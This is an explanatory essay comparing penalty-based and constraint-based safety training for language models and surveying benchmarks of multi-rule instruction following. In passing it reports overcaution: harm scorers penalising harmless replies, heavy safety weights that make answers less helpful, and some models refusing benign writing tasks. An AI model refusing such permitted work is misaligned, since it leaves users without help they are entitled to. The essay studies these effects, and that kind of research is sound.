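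### Training on averages

A developer who trains a language model chooses *x* only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it answers. The same parameters produce the replies to every customer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) first states the intended rule, a harm score of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. It then replaces that rule with a limit on the average score, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the rule for all possible replies.

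During training, the weight on harm rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the credit example, a developer could start with *λ* = 0, let the model find its best offer, add half the violation to *λ*, and repeat. The offers would be $30, $20, $15 and $12.50 as *λ* rose from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, towards 2. The procedure finds the multiplier without anyone calculating it, but every offer along the way breaks the rule.

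Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts from the second round on, reduced the share of harmful replies in their test from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human labellers judged a reply safe only if it avoided all 14 kinds of harm on a list, so the model learned 14 rules through a single score. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive method. However, these runs do not show how a clipped penalty would have performed, because they used the harm score without clipping and so kept rewarding replies for being safer than necessary.

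A limit on average harm lets harmless replies offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. If one reply has a harm score of −10 and another a score of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second reply is unsafe. Peng and colleagues clip the scores before averaging by setting negative ones to zero, so the two replies count as 0 and 5 and the average is 2.5. Since clipped scores cannot be negative, their average is zero only if every reply is safe. In one experiment, they started from a model that already met the average limit while nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with clipped scores reduced the number of unsafe replies.

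Clipping each score helps only if the limit on average harm is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that any positive limit leaves room for severe failures. For example, 5% of replies could have a violation score of 2 and the rest zero, for an average of only 0.1. Their own method, designed for retraining a model on new tasks without losing its safety, limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount. The limit was 5% in their main experiments. The guarantee is exact only when each training step uses all the safety examples. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, and the sampling noise can lead to violations of the limit.

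*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* summarises other successors to Safe RLHF, some of which also change the form of the limit. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet its safety limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of harm instead of only its mean. SafeDPO keeps the original aim but reaches it with supervised learning. Wachi and colleagues train for usefulness first and safety second, which in theory leads to the same optimum as training for both at once.

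### A fixed penalty in practice

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty weight and clips the harm score only after averaging it across replies, so safe replies can still offset harmful ones. The paper argues that a rule for every reply would make training brittle because it would depend on the single worst case.

Its theorem gives a sufficient weight. If no usefulness score exceeds *R*, a weight of at least *R*/*ε* keeps the best-scoring model's average harm within *ε* of the limit. (The printed proof assumes that average usefulness is non-negative. If it can be negative, the same argument needs twice the weight.) This is a worst-case bound and can be far above the weight actually needed. In the credit example, with usefulness running from 0 to 4.5 and a tolerance of $1, or *ε* = 0.1, the bound gives a weight of 45, although 2 is enough to remove the violation completely. The researchers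 chose a moderate weight by experiment, without calculating *R*. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-scoring model, which nobody can check for a language model, so tests are still needed to show whether the actual model stays within the limit.

The researchers compared their method with Safe RLHF by changing the model that scores harm and, separately, the way training enforces the limit. Human judges then rated the replies to prompts from the researchers' own test set.

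| Harm scorer | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed clipped penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Fixed clipped penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

On its own, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe replies by 6.3 percentage points, and the new harm scorer raised it by 11.3. Together they raised it by 29.6. How harm was measured therefore mattered at least as much as how the limit was enforced. The older scorer reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a reply suggesting that a novelist have a character call a locksmith. A penalty based on such a score discourages the model from giving harmless replies, and increasing the penalty's weight strengthens this effect.

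A heavier penalty made replies safer but often less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request, remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, every reply scored as safe, but many became less helpful, including ones that had been safe to begin with. In the credit example, raising the weight from 2 to 30 changes nothing because the penalty is zero for every acceptable offer, but a learned harm score also penalizes replies that are only close to being harmful. According to the paper, the right weight depends on the task.

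A system can apply a penalty to each reply by using it to choose among finished drafts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also tests this. A model writes ten replies, and the system sends the one with the highest usefulness minus clipped penalty. More than 90% of the chosen replies were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. If at least one of the ten is safe, the theorem still applies, and a large enough weight keeps the chosen reply's harm score within *ε* of the limit. *Safety Game* uses no weight. It selects the most helpful answer that keeps overall risk below a chosen limit, or a safe default if nothing qualifies.

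### Constraints against penalties

Ramirez and colleagues would have developers state a limit and let training find the weights, as Safe RLHF does. They argue this partly because finding a good fixed weight can take many training runs. To train a network in which half the connections are zero, they needed seven full runs with different fixed weights, and they cite work in which an adaptive multiplier needed only one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, produced an average of 70%. With an adaptive multiplier, 15 of 20 settings for how fast the multiplier changes did, and the classifier was right 84% of the time, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good fixed weight.

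They also argue that limits make a shop more accountable than weights do. Anyone can see that a shop has relaxed its rule if it raises its limit on unsafe replies from 1% to 2%, but lowering a weight from 9 to 7 looks like routine tuning. This seems right, and it applies to clipped penalties too, since nobody can tell from a weight of 7 how many customers will receive an unsafe e-mail.

But stating a limit does not ensure that the trained model meets it. The guarantees for adaptive multipliers come from convex problems, and training a language model is not convex. In the cosine example with *ε* = 0.5, the best multiplier for the unclipped sum is 1. At that value, *x* = 0, which obeys the rule, scores the same as *x* = π/2, which breaks it, and an even mixture of the two meets the limit on average. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) explains more generally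 that without convexity, the optimal multipliers may fix only an average over several models, so they cannot show that any one of them is acceptable. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) adjust two multipliers to correct a change made to a model's internal signals. They say that their method likewise does not guarantee that the result satisfies the limits exactly, although it came close in their experiments.

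The multipliers can also fail to settle. In the cosine example, plain updates do not converge, and Ramirez and colleagues found the solution only after damping them. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, how to design updates with a convergence guarantee for the final model, the one a developer would use, was an open question before the paper's own proposal.

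Several methods combine the two approaches. The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier. In the credit example, with the quadratic weight fixed at 9, the first offer is $12, as before. The developer then sets the multiplier to 9 times the violation, or 1.8, and the next offer is $10.20. Another update gives $10.02. Each round removes nine tenths of the remaining violation, without the huge weight that a quadratic penalty alone would need. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses this method with a separate multiplier for every training example, so that easy examples cannot make up for hard ones. It reports fewer severe violations with little loss of performance on three small tasks. However, a new customer's message has no multiplier, so the model has to generalise to it.

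Dhillon and colleagues approach the limit from the other side, with a *barrier* that grows as an output nears breaking a rule. Adding −*μ* log(1 − *x*) to the task loss gives an offer of $9.51 at *μ* = 0.1 and $9.95 at *μ* = 0.01. For language models they use a softened version that also works outside the limit, and they again limit averages. They cannot guarantee that this method converges, but in their experiments it met the limits with a lower task loss than adaptive multipliers, which they found extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

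Fixed penalties avoid much of this machinery. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) uses them for that reason, citing the instability of multipliers in deep learning and the success of penalties in tasks from image segmentation to models of heat flow. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a penalty needs only standard training software, often works well enough after moderate tuning, and suits preferences that have no clear threshold. Penalties also cope better with some kinds of noise, because a fixed weight doesn't fluctuate the way a multiplier does when it follows a noisy estimate of the violation. If the shop's software misreads an offer of $10 as $10.50, a quadratic penalty with a weight of 9 adds about 0.01 to the loss, whereas a strict limit rejects an acceptable e-mail. The same tolerance lets a penalty-weighted model answer when no output satisfies every rule,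 but it also lets a real offer of $10.50 through.

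## Whether the two designs end in different places

Scofield holds that agents acting in turn settle on solutions that a single agent applying all the rules at once generally cannot reach. The previous two sections seem to support this, since the repair agents approached the joint acceptable set while the penalty-weighted model offered a $12 credit when the cap was $10. But that model was also pursuing a task objective and the repair agents were not, so a fair comparison would give both designs the same task.

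### The case against the single model

Scofield begins with a concession: if a single model could move a draft straight to the nearest point that satisfies every rule, dividing the rules would bring no advantage. The next premise is that real models do not work this way. However a single model reasons internally, it resolves competing rules by trading them off, and Scofield represents this as one update *S*:

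*S*(*x*) = the point *z* for which *w*₁*p*₁(*z*) + … + *w*ₘ*p*ₘ(*z*) + ½‖*z* − *x*‖² is smallest.

The last term keeps the edit small, which makes the update a *proximal step*. Scofield reasons that because the penalties are added together, the model may break one rule if that lowers the penalty for another. The drafts it settles on would then be compromises that may lie outside the joint acceptable set *A*. Or the model might reduce a large set of acceptable drafts to a single one. Repair agents do not change any draft in *A*, so all of *A* remains after any number of rounds.

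The paper shows formally that if *A* is smaller than each agent's own acceptable set, no agent in the team has *A* as its set of resting drafts. This result compares the team with one of its own members. For example, a privacy agent working alone leaves wrong refund terms in place because nobody authorised it to correct them. The result does not cover a single model that has all the rules, so the case against that model depends on the claim about trade-offs.

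### Compatible rules and no task

In Scofield's paper too, a penalty is zero when a draft satisfies its rule and positive otherwise. Suppose at least one draft satisfies every rule and all the weights are positive. The weighted sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a draft satisfies every rule. So the drafts with the lowest sum are exactly the joint acceptable set, whatever the weights are.

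This argument doesn't use distances or convexity, so it applies to e-mails without a function that turns them into points. It also shows why the claim about trade-offs is wrong. Breaking one rule can lower the total penalty only if it lowers some other penalty, and in an acceptable draft all the other penalties are already zero.

The fixed points of the update *S* form the same set, *A*. If a draft *x* is in *A*, its penalties and the distance term are both zero, so *S* leaves it unchanged. If *x* is outside *A*, let *F* be its weighted sum of penalties and let *D* be its distance from some acceptable point. By convexity, moving a fraction *t* of the way to that point lowers the sum by at least *tF*, while the distance term adds only ½*t*²*D*². For small enough *t*, the reduction is larger than the added term, so *S* moves the draft. By a classical result on proximal steps, repeating the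 update makes the draft converge to a point in *A*.

The designs can still differ in speed. In the example with two lines crossing at (0, 0), one round of repairs moves the draft from 1 unit away from the crossing point to 0.5. If the single model's penalties are half the squared distances to the lines, one update from the same starting point leaves the draft 0.73 away when both weights are 1, and 0.24 away when both are 10.

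*S* also does not reduce the acceptable drafts to one favourite, since it leaves each of them unchanged. Choosing one would take a further preference. In Scofield's worked comparison, which uses three penalties that cannot all be zero at once, the single model has such a preference, an extra term that pulls it towards the origin, but the agents do not.

Each soft repair agent takes a proximal step on its own penalty alone. Under Scofield's own Theorem 6.2, these agents end up minimising the same sum as a single model with equal weights if their step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

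Optimisation researchers use this kind of turn-taking because it minimises a sum. In *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, Bertsekas (2015) surveys such methods and proves a similar convergence result for convex functions with bounded slopes. One of his applications is a network of sensors that pass an estimate from one to the next. Each sensor adjusts the estimate using only its own data, and the whole objective doesn't need to be available at any one location. Scofield counts it as a sign of emergence that no agent optimises the overall objective or has all the rules, but the sensor network has both properties and can still end up where a central computer would.

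Exact repairs and penalties also differ less than the argument requires. Suppose an agent's penalty is *γ* times the distance to its acceptable set. Bertsekas shows that a proximal step of size *α* then moves the draft a distance of *αγ* straight towards the set, or all the way if the set is closer than that. If *γ* is large enough, this agent therefore makes the same change as an exact repair agent.

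Scofield's comparison of exact agents with a soft single model is uneven, because the same paper describes real agents' edits as "approximate, incremental, and soft". If both designs are exact, or both are soft, they reach the same set whenever the rules are compatible and there is no task objective.

### Giving both designs a task

Now suppose the most useful draft is (2, 0), which satisfies rule 1 (*x*₂ = 0) but breaks rule 2 (*x*₂ = *x*₁). Only (0, 0) satisfies both rules. Before each round of repairs, a task agent moves the draft halfway towards (2, 0). In the shop example, this means making each version of the e-mail a little more pleasing.

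If a round starts at (*x*, 0), the task agent moves the draft to ((*x* + 2)/2, 0). Agent 2 and then agent 1 make their repairs, which together halve the first coordinate, so the round ends at ((*x* + 2)/4, 0). The loop settles where *x* = (*x* + 2)/4, so every round then ends at (2/3, 0). That draft satisfies rule 1 but misses rule 2's line by about 0.47, even though each repair agent did its own job perfectly.

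The draft keeps moving within a round, from (2/3, 0) to (4/3, 0), then to (2/3, 2/3) and back to (2/3, 0). Bertsekas describes this as typical when the step size is constant. Over repeated rounds, he writes, each position in the round converges, but to a different point from the others.

Without a task agent, the order of the repairs could change which acceptable draft the loop approached, but with one, it determines which rule the final draft breaks. If agent 1 goes first and agent 2 last, the rounds end at (2/3, 2/3), which satisfies rule 2 and misses rule 1 by 0.67.

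For comparison, the single model's task loss is half the squared distance to (2, 0). The task agent's halfway move is a proximal step on this loss, so both designs use the same measure of usefulness. The model's penalties are the distances to the two lines, each multiplied by the same weight.

| Design | Final draft | Distance from rule 2's line |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, weight 1 | (1.29, 0) | 0.91 |
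| Single model, weight 2 | (0.59, 0) | 0.41 |
| Single model, weight 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Repair agents, task agent goes half the way | (0.67, 0) | 0.47 |
| Repair agents, task agent goes a tenth of the way | (0.18, 0) | 0.13 |
| Repair agents, task agent goes a hundredth of the way | (0.02, 0) | 0.014 |

So the divided team also trades rules against usefulness, and the length of the task agent's move acts as a weight. In this example the single model does better, because a distance penalty is exact in the sense of the credit example, so any weight of about 2.83 or more gives the one acceptable draft. The team never quite reaches that draft while the task agent's moves keep a fixed length, but it does if they shrink towards zero at a suitable rate.

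Adding more agents can make the gap worse. For constant steps on penalties with bounded slopes, Bertsekas gives an upper limit on how far the sum stays above its minimum. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of agents if they act in a fixed order, but only in proportion to their number if each turn goes to an agent picked at random. With ten agents, the limit for the fixed order is about eight times as high. (These are worst cases, and a particular team may do much better.)

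The single model's advantage also has conditions. In the result Bertsekas proves, the weight must exceed the product of two numbers. The first is the steepest rate at which the task loss changes, and the second measures how far a draft can be from satisfying all the rules while nearly satisfying each one. For two lines, the second number depends on the angle between them. The necessary weight is 2.83 at 45 degrees, as above, but about 11.5 at 10 degrees. The narrow angle that makes the repair agents take 150 rounds therefore also requires a heavier weight in the single model.

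Sometimes no penalty weight is large enough to keep the draft within the acceptable sets. Suppose these sets are two discs that touch at a single point, and the task pulls the draft sideways from that point. A small sideways step of length *ε* takes the draft only about *ε*²/2 away from each disc, so the improvement on the task outweighs the penalties. This case fails the condition on the second number, which Bertsekas left out of the original version of the survey and added after other researchers pointed out the omission. Repair agents also do badly here, because their corrections near the point of contact are tiny and a task agent easily undoes them.

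A simple remedy for the team is to remove the task agent before the end. From (2/3, 0), six more rounds of repairs without that agent bring the draft within 0.01 of both lines. If the system releases a draft only when it passes every rule within that tolerance, it cannot release one with the 0.47 violation. (With no tolerance, the loop would never stop.) But this protection comes from the release condition, which the shop could also impose on a single model's draft.

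### One model that takes the rules in turn

A single model can also be trained without combining everything into one sum. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) presents constraint-rectified policy optimisation, a training method that needs no weights. Before each training step, the method estimates the model's average cost under every limit. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the step improves the task reward. Otherwise, the method picks any one violated limit and reduces only that cost. It draws the final model at random from the versions that met every limit within the tolerance, so it has a built-in release condition.

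The guarantee holds in two idealised settings, one with a finite table of situations and one with a two-layer neural network. The lost reward and the violation of each limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* training steps, up to an approximation error in the neural case. Halving the bound on the violation therefore takes four times as many steps. The known rate for the adaptive-multiplier method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison was 1/*T*^¼, so halving its bound would take sixteen times as many.

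Adaptive multipliers and training by turns were both tested on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. Each problem had two limits. The adaptive multipliers eventually satisfied the limits, but they enforced them too strictly or too loosely along the way and earned less reward. Training by turns met the limits sooner and then stayed close to them. As with Safe RLHF, the limits apply only to averages.

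Another way to take turns is to train for one goal completely and then for the next. The stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, called SACPO, does this with usefulness and safety, and the reason it can match combined training is a fact about exponentials. Let *r*(*y*) be the usefulness of a reply *y* and *g*(*y*) its safety score. Training pulls the model towards high scores, while a second force of strength *β* holds it near its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each reply by

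exp((*r*(*y*) + *λg*(*y*))/*β*) = exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) · exp(*λg*(*y*)/*β*),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Here *λ* is the weight on safety. Training for usefulness supplies the first factor and training for safety the second, and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

Suppose the shop's model starts out equally likely to send the correct e-mail or the one with the false promise. The false promise scores one point higher on usefulness and three points lower on safety, and *β* and *λ* are both 1. Training for usefulness raises the probability of the false promise to 73%, and training for safety then lowers it to 12%. In the opposite order, it falls to 5% and then rises to 12%. The second stage undoes part of the first, much as one agent undoes another's edit. The model ends with the same compromise as if it had trained for both at once, and it still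 sends the false promise to about one customer in eight.

Wachi and colleagues tested stepwise training on Alpaca-7B, the same small model the Safe RLHF researchers had used. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Several of the stepwise models beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The order of training usually made little difference, as the theory predicts, but it clearly mattered in at least one setting. The researchers had no definite explanation for this, but suspected imperfect training or limits in what the model could represent. Replacing the training method used in the safety stage with another made the results much worse.

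The stepwise method still needs a value for *λ*, and Wachi and colleagues call the choice an unresolved issue. They work around it by training one model for usefulness only, retraining a copy with a deliberately high weight on safety, and averaging the parameters of the two. Changing the proportions in that average then adjusts the balance between usefulness and safety without more training.

One model can even play the whole team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers teams in which every agent runs on the same language model and differs only in its instructions and tools. A single model can receive the privacy agent's instructions, then the medical agent's, then the refund agent's, all in one conversation. If each turn has the same instructions and the same visible text as in the team, then the model faces the same question and gives its answers with the same probabilities.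 By induction over the turns, the complete transcripts also have the same probabilities. (The proof assumes that tools behave predictably, that only the visible history determines whose turn is next, and that any randomness in choosing words is shared.)

In the experiments, GPT-4o mini ran team workflows for programming, mathematics and question answering, both as separate agents and as one agent in a continuous conversation. With one set of workflows, the single agent scored 0 to 0.7 percentage points higher on six tests. With another set, its score ranged from 1.0 point higher to 3.7 points lower. The continuous conversation kept everything from earlier turns, whereas separate agents may see only part of it, so the experiments did not exactly match the theory. None of the tests involved safety rules, and the result does not cover teams whose agents run on different models.

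### What separate agents may still add

Scofield could reply that real models do not minimise the stated sum. A developer who lists ten rules in a prompt has not specified ten penalties, and the model may fail to apply one of the rules. Its earlier training also favours pleasing answers, which amounts to an unlisted task objective. So a single model may well settle outside the joint acceptable set even when the rules are compatible, as Scofield assumes.

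This is a good reply, but it makes the claim an empirical one, because the advantage would then depend on whether a language model follows one rule more reliably than ten. Every repair agent built on the same model also has the tendency to give pleasing answers. A refund agent might shorten the promised period to 30 days and add a friendly remark about the customer's recovery.

Separate turns do make it easier to see how each rule is enforced. The shop can test the privacy agent on its own, replace it without retraining anything else, and keep a record of which agent changed which words. In the example with the task agent, that record would show agent 2 making a repair of the same length, 0.94, in every round. Repairs shrink towards zero when the loop contains only compatible rules, so a repair that stays the same size is a sign that something else in the loop keeps undoing it. A developer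 who computes penalties can get similar information by logging each one separately. A single model that plays the roles in turn leaves the same kind of record as separate agents, but a model that reads ten rules and returns one finished e-mail does not.

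## How well language models keep many rules, alone and divided

Whether separate agents can improve on a single model depends partly on how much less reliably a language model follows ten rules than one. Vasileva (2026) measured this for 15 models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Each model took a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, in which it wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules at once, and ordinary programs checked every rule.

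### Each rule and all the rules

The test draws on 36 kinds of rules. A prompt with four of them might ask for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, has no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other rules set the exact number of words, ban digits, or require the first letters of the sentences to spell a word.

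Vasileva scores the answers in two ways. Suppose there are *m* prompts with *k* rules each, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if answer *i* satisfies rule *j* and 0 if it breaks it. The *per-rule rate* is the plain average of these results:

(1/*mk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ.

The *joint satisfaction rate* multiplies the results within each answer before averaging, so a single broken rule reduces an answer's score to zero:

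(1/*m*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ · *s*ᵢ₂ · … · *s*ᵢₖ).

If the shop sends three e-mails and each breaks a different one of its three rules, the per-rule rate is 67% and the joint rate is zero. If one e-mail breaks all three rules and the other two break none, both rates are 67%.

With a single rule, the 15 models satisfied it 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they satisfied each rule 40.7% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. The per-rule rate fell smoothly, roughly as 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of rules, so each added rule lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the average rates for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points.

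| Model | Per-rule rate, 1 rule | Per-rule rate, 8 rules | Joint rate first falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 rules |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half by the third rule. Models that were good at single rules could not always combine them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came second with one rule but met fewer than a third of the requirements when there were eight.

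The joint rate falls because more rules give a model more chances to slip, and because each rule gets harder to keep when others accompany it. The added difficulty had a large effect on GPT-5.5. If it had kept each of eight rules as reliably as it kept a single rule, with independent slips, it would have satisfied all eight 88% of the time. With only seven rules, it satisfied all of them less than half the time.

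That gap is the best argument in these data for dividing the rules. A team could in principle reach the 88% if each agent handled one rule as if it were the only one, without disturbing the others' work. Vasileva did not test such a team, and keeping agents from disturbing each other's work is hard, as shown by the shop's account number going in and out of the e-mail.

### Whether the rules compete

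Scofield assumes that single models trade compatible rules off against each other. If they did, an answer that satisfied one rule would be more likely than usual to break the other, and the results for the two rules would be negatively correlated.

Vasileva calculated these correlations for 601 pairs of rules, comparing only prompts with the same number of rules. On this scale, 1 means two rules always pass or fail together, 0 means no connection, and −1 means exactly one of them passes every time. The mean was +0.067, and more than half the pairs lay within 0.05 of zero. Only one pair, a rule about steadily growing sentences and a ranking puzzle, fell below −0.05, with a correlation of −0.055.

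The high correlations occur where one mistake breaks two rules. A rule that sets the number of sentences and a rule that makes their first letters spell a word had a correlation of 0.50, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both. The shop would see the same pattern with one rule on the length of the return period and another on the last date for returns.

Mathematically, penalties give a model no reason to break one rule for the sake of another when it can keep both. These results fit that mathematics better than they fit Scofield's description of it. The models seem to have made separate mistakes rather than broken some rules in order to keep others.

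The evidence has gaps, though. Vasileva's software removed combinations of rules that it recognised as contradictory, and trade-offs are most likely where rules nearly conflict. The test also did not score the quality of the essays, so it could not detect a model breaking a rule to please the reader, as in the e-mail with the false 45-day promise.

Vasileva goes too far in concluding that failures are nearly independent and that joint success is therefore roughly the product of the per-rule rates. Eight independent rules at 40.7% each would give a joint rate of 0.08%, about one seventieth of the actual 5.7%. Part of the difference comes from averaging over unequal models. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power before averaging increases the prediction to 1.5%, mostly because of GPT-5.5. The remaining difference suggests that failures cluster, with some answers breaking many rules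 and others breaking none. GPT-5.5 kept all six rules in at least half of the six-rule prompts, compared with the 40% expected from independent failures at its per-rule rate.

Some of this clustering has little to do with the rules themselves. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to write the text in about half of the cases they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required markers only 47% of the time, and otherwise the programs checked everything it had written, including visible reasoning. A refusal or a missing marker can break most of the rules at once. (Weak correlations also add up. In a standard statistical model of clustering, the beta-binomial, a correlation of 0.067 between all pairs makes it about six times as likely that an answer satisfies all eight rules.)

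### Which rules suffer, and how far to trust the numbers

As rules were added, those about overall structure, such as exact numbers of words or sentences, lost reliability twice as fast as those about particular letters and words. Models avoided a banned word in 90% of cases. They followed the rule against using any word twice in only 28%, although their average score for partial compliance with it was 79%. They evidently interpreted the rule correctly but broke it somewhere in the text. Across all 36 kinds of rule, those with the largest gap between partial and full compliance tended to lose reliability fastest.

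This evidence suggests that a model should keep a ban on printing a particular phone number fairly well, even with a long list of other rules to follow. There is no such evidence for the rule against medical advice, because the test includes only rules that a program can check. Vasileva left out tone, factual accuracy and everything else that requires judgement. The results are about form, and they may be different for safety rules.

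The low scores also partly reflect the test conditions. Fourteen of the 15 models could write at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and some used much of that limit on reasoning. The exception, Claude 4.7 Opus, ranked second with a limit of 16,384 tokens, after ranking tenth with 4,096.

Some prompts may not have had any acceptable answer. Vasileva's software rejected combinations with known conflicts, about 98% of the candidates at twelve rules, but it did not produce texts to show that the remaining combinations could be satisfied. The published list of blocked pairs omits at least one contradiction, between a rule requiring the text to state its word count in digits and a rule banning digits. Each of Jiang and colleagues' cases has a known solution, and the strongest of the newer models they tested satisfied nearly all the compositional cases at the first attempt.

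### Longer lists and working prompts

Models can follow much longer lists of rules when the rules are easier. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules were always the same, covering the length, number of paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
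|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The table gives the share of essays with no violations. Claude Sonnet 5 kept ten of these rules far more often than most of Vasileva's models kept three, so the number of rules a language model can handle is not fixed. But compliance eventually declines as rules are added, and small lapses are enough to cause this. If lapses were independent, keeping all forty rules in 23.8% of essays would mean that the model kept each rule 96.5% of the time.

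The number of rules mattered more than how a developer presented them. Eliav wrote the same list as headed bullet points, plain lines, running prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving the list from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, to the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to the fifth. Vasileva shuffled the rules within each prompt and found that their position had almost no effect.

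Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications, with an average of 1,723 words and 11.9 rules each. Among the models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, the best per-rule rate was 59.8% and the best joint rate was 27.2%. If a model had a 59.8% chance of following each of twelve rules independently, its joint rate would be about 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the prompts varied in length and difficulty, but failures seem to cluster even more strongly here than in Vasileva's test.

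Conditional rules, which apply only under a stated condition, were especially hard for the models that Qi and colleagues tested. For example, the shop might tell the model that if a customer asks a medical question, it should refuse to answer and give the number of a helpline. The best model satisfied only 41.5% of conditional rules.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews many such studies and argues that their results are hard to compare because the rules differ in difficulty and affect the same text. Kutomanov's own test avoids both problems by using one simple kind of rule, replacing a given word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, could handle about 37 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. The test isolates capacity, but its task is very different from writing to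 a customer.

### Planning, revising and trying again

If one model keeps too few rules, a developer might get it to keep more without adding other agents. Vasileva tested three ways to do this, each on three models.

Requiring models to plan before writing did not help. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested with and without an instruction to plan, both times with the same token allowance, which was larger than before. The fitted curves for both conditions give a per-rule rate of 64% at eight rules. The larger allowance did help DeepSeek, whose joint rate first fell below half at five rules instead of three, with or without a plan.

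In the revision trial, the model read its own answer, looked for broken rules and wrote a second version. This raised the joint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Jiang and colleagues found much larger gains from revision, but their models were newer, had up to eight attempts and received a complete list of violations each time. A model that has to find its own mistakes may leave many uncorrected, so accurate checking could matter more than dividing the writing.

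The remaining method was to generate five answers and count a success if any one of them satisfied every rule. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

If five attempts failed independently, an initial success rate of 33% would rise to about 87% for getting at least one good answer, a gain of over 50 percentage points. The largest gains Vasileva found were 22 to 24 points. The five answers were almost always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. To benefit from even this smaller gain, someone must be able to recognise the good answer among the five, which is easy for word counts and hard for medical advice. The model also has to write five times as much, and no single attempt becomes more reliable.

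### Judging a text under several policies

Checkers that only judge must also handle many rules if the developer gives them all to one model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an internal test of this. Each model received a text and several content policies, and OpenAI counted its answer as correct only if it gave the right verdict under every policy.

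The larger of the two safeguard models got everything right for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the larger safeguard model scored 32.5%, so training for this task raised the score by almost 14 points without dividing the policies.

OpenAI does not say how many policies the test included, so the 46.3% alone cannot show whether one judge had too much to do. If errors were independent, it would correspond to 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 93% with ten. OpenAI also does not report results for the same texts judged under one policy at a time, which would show whether separate calls do better. The safeguard models scored about 80% or higher on two public collections of texts, but those scores use a different measure and different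 texts.

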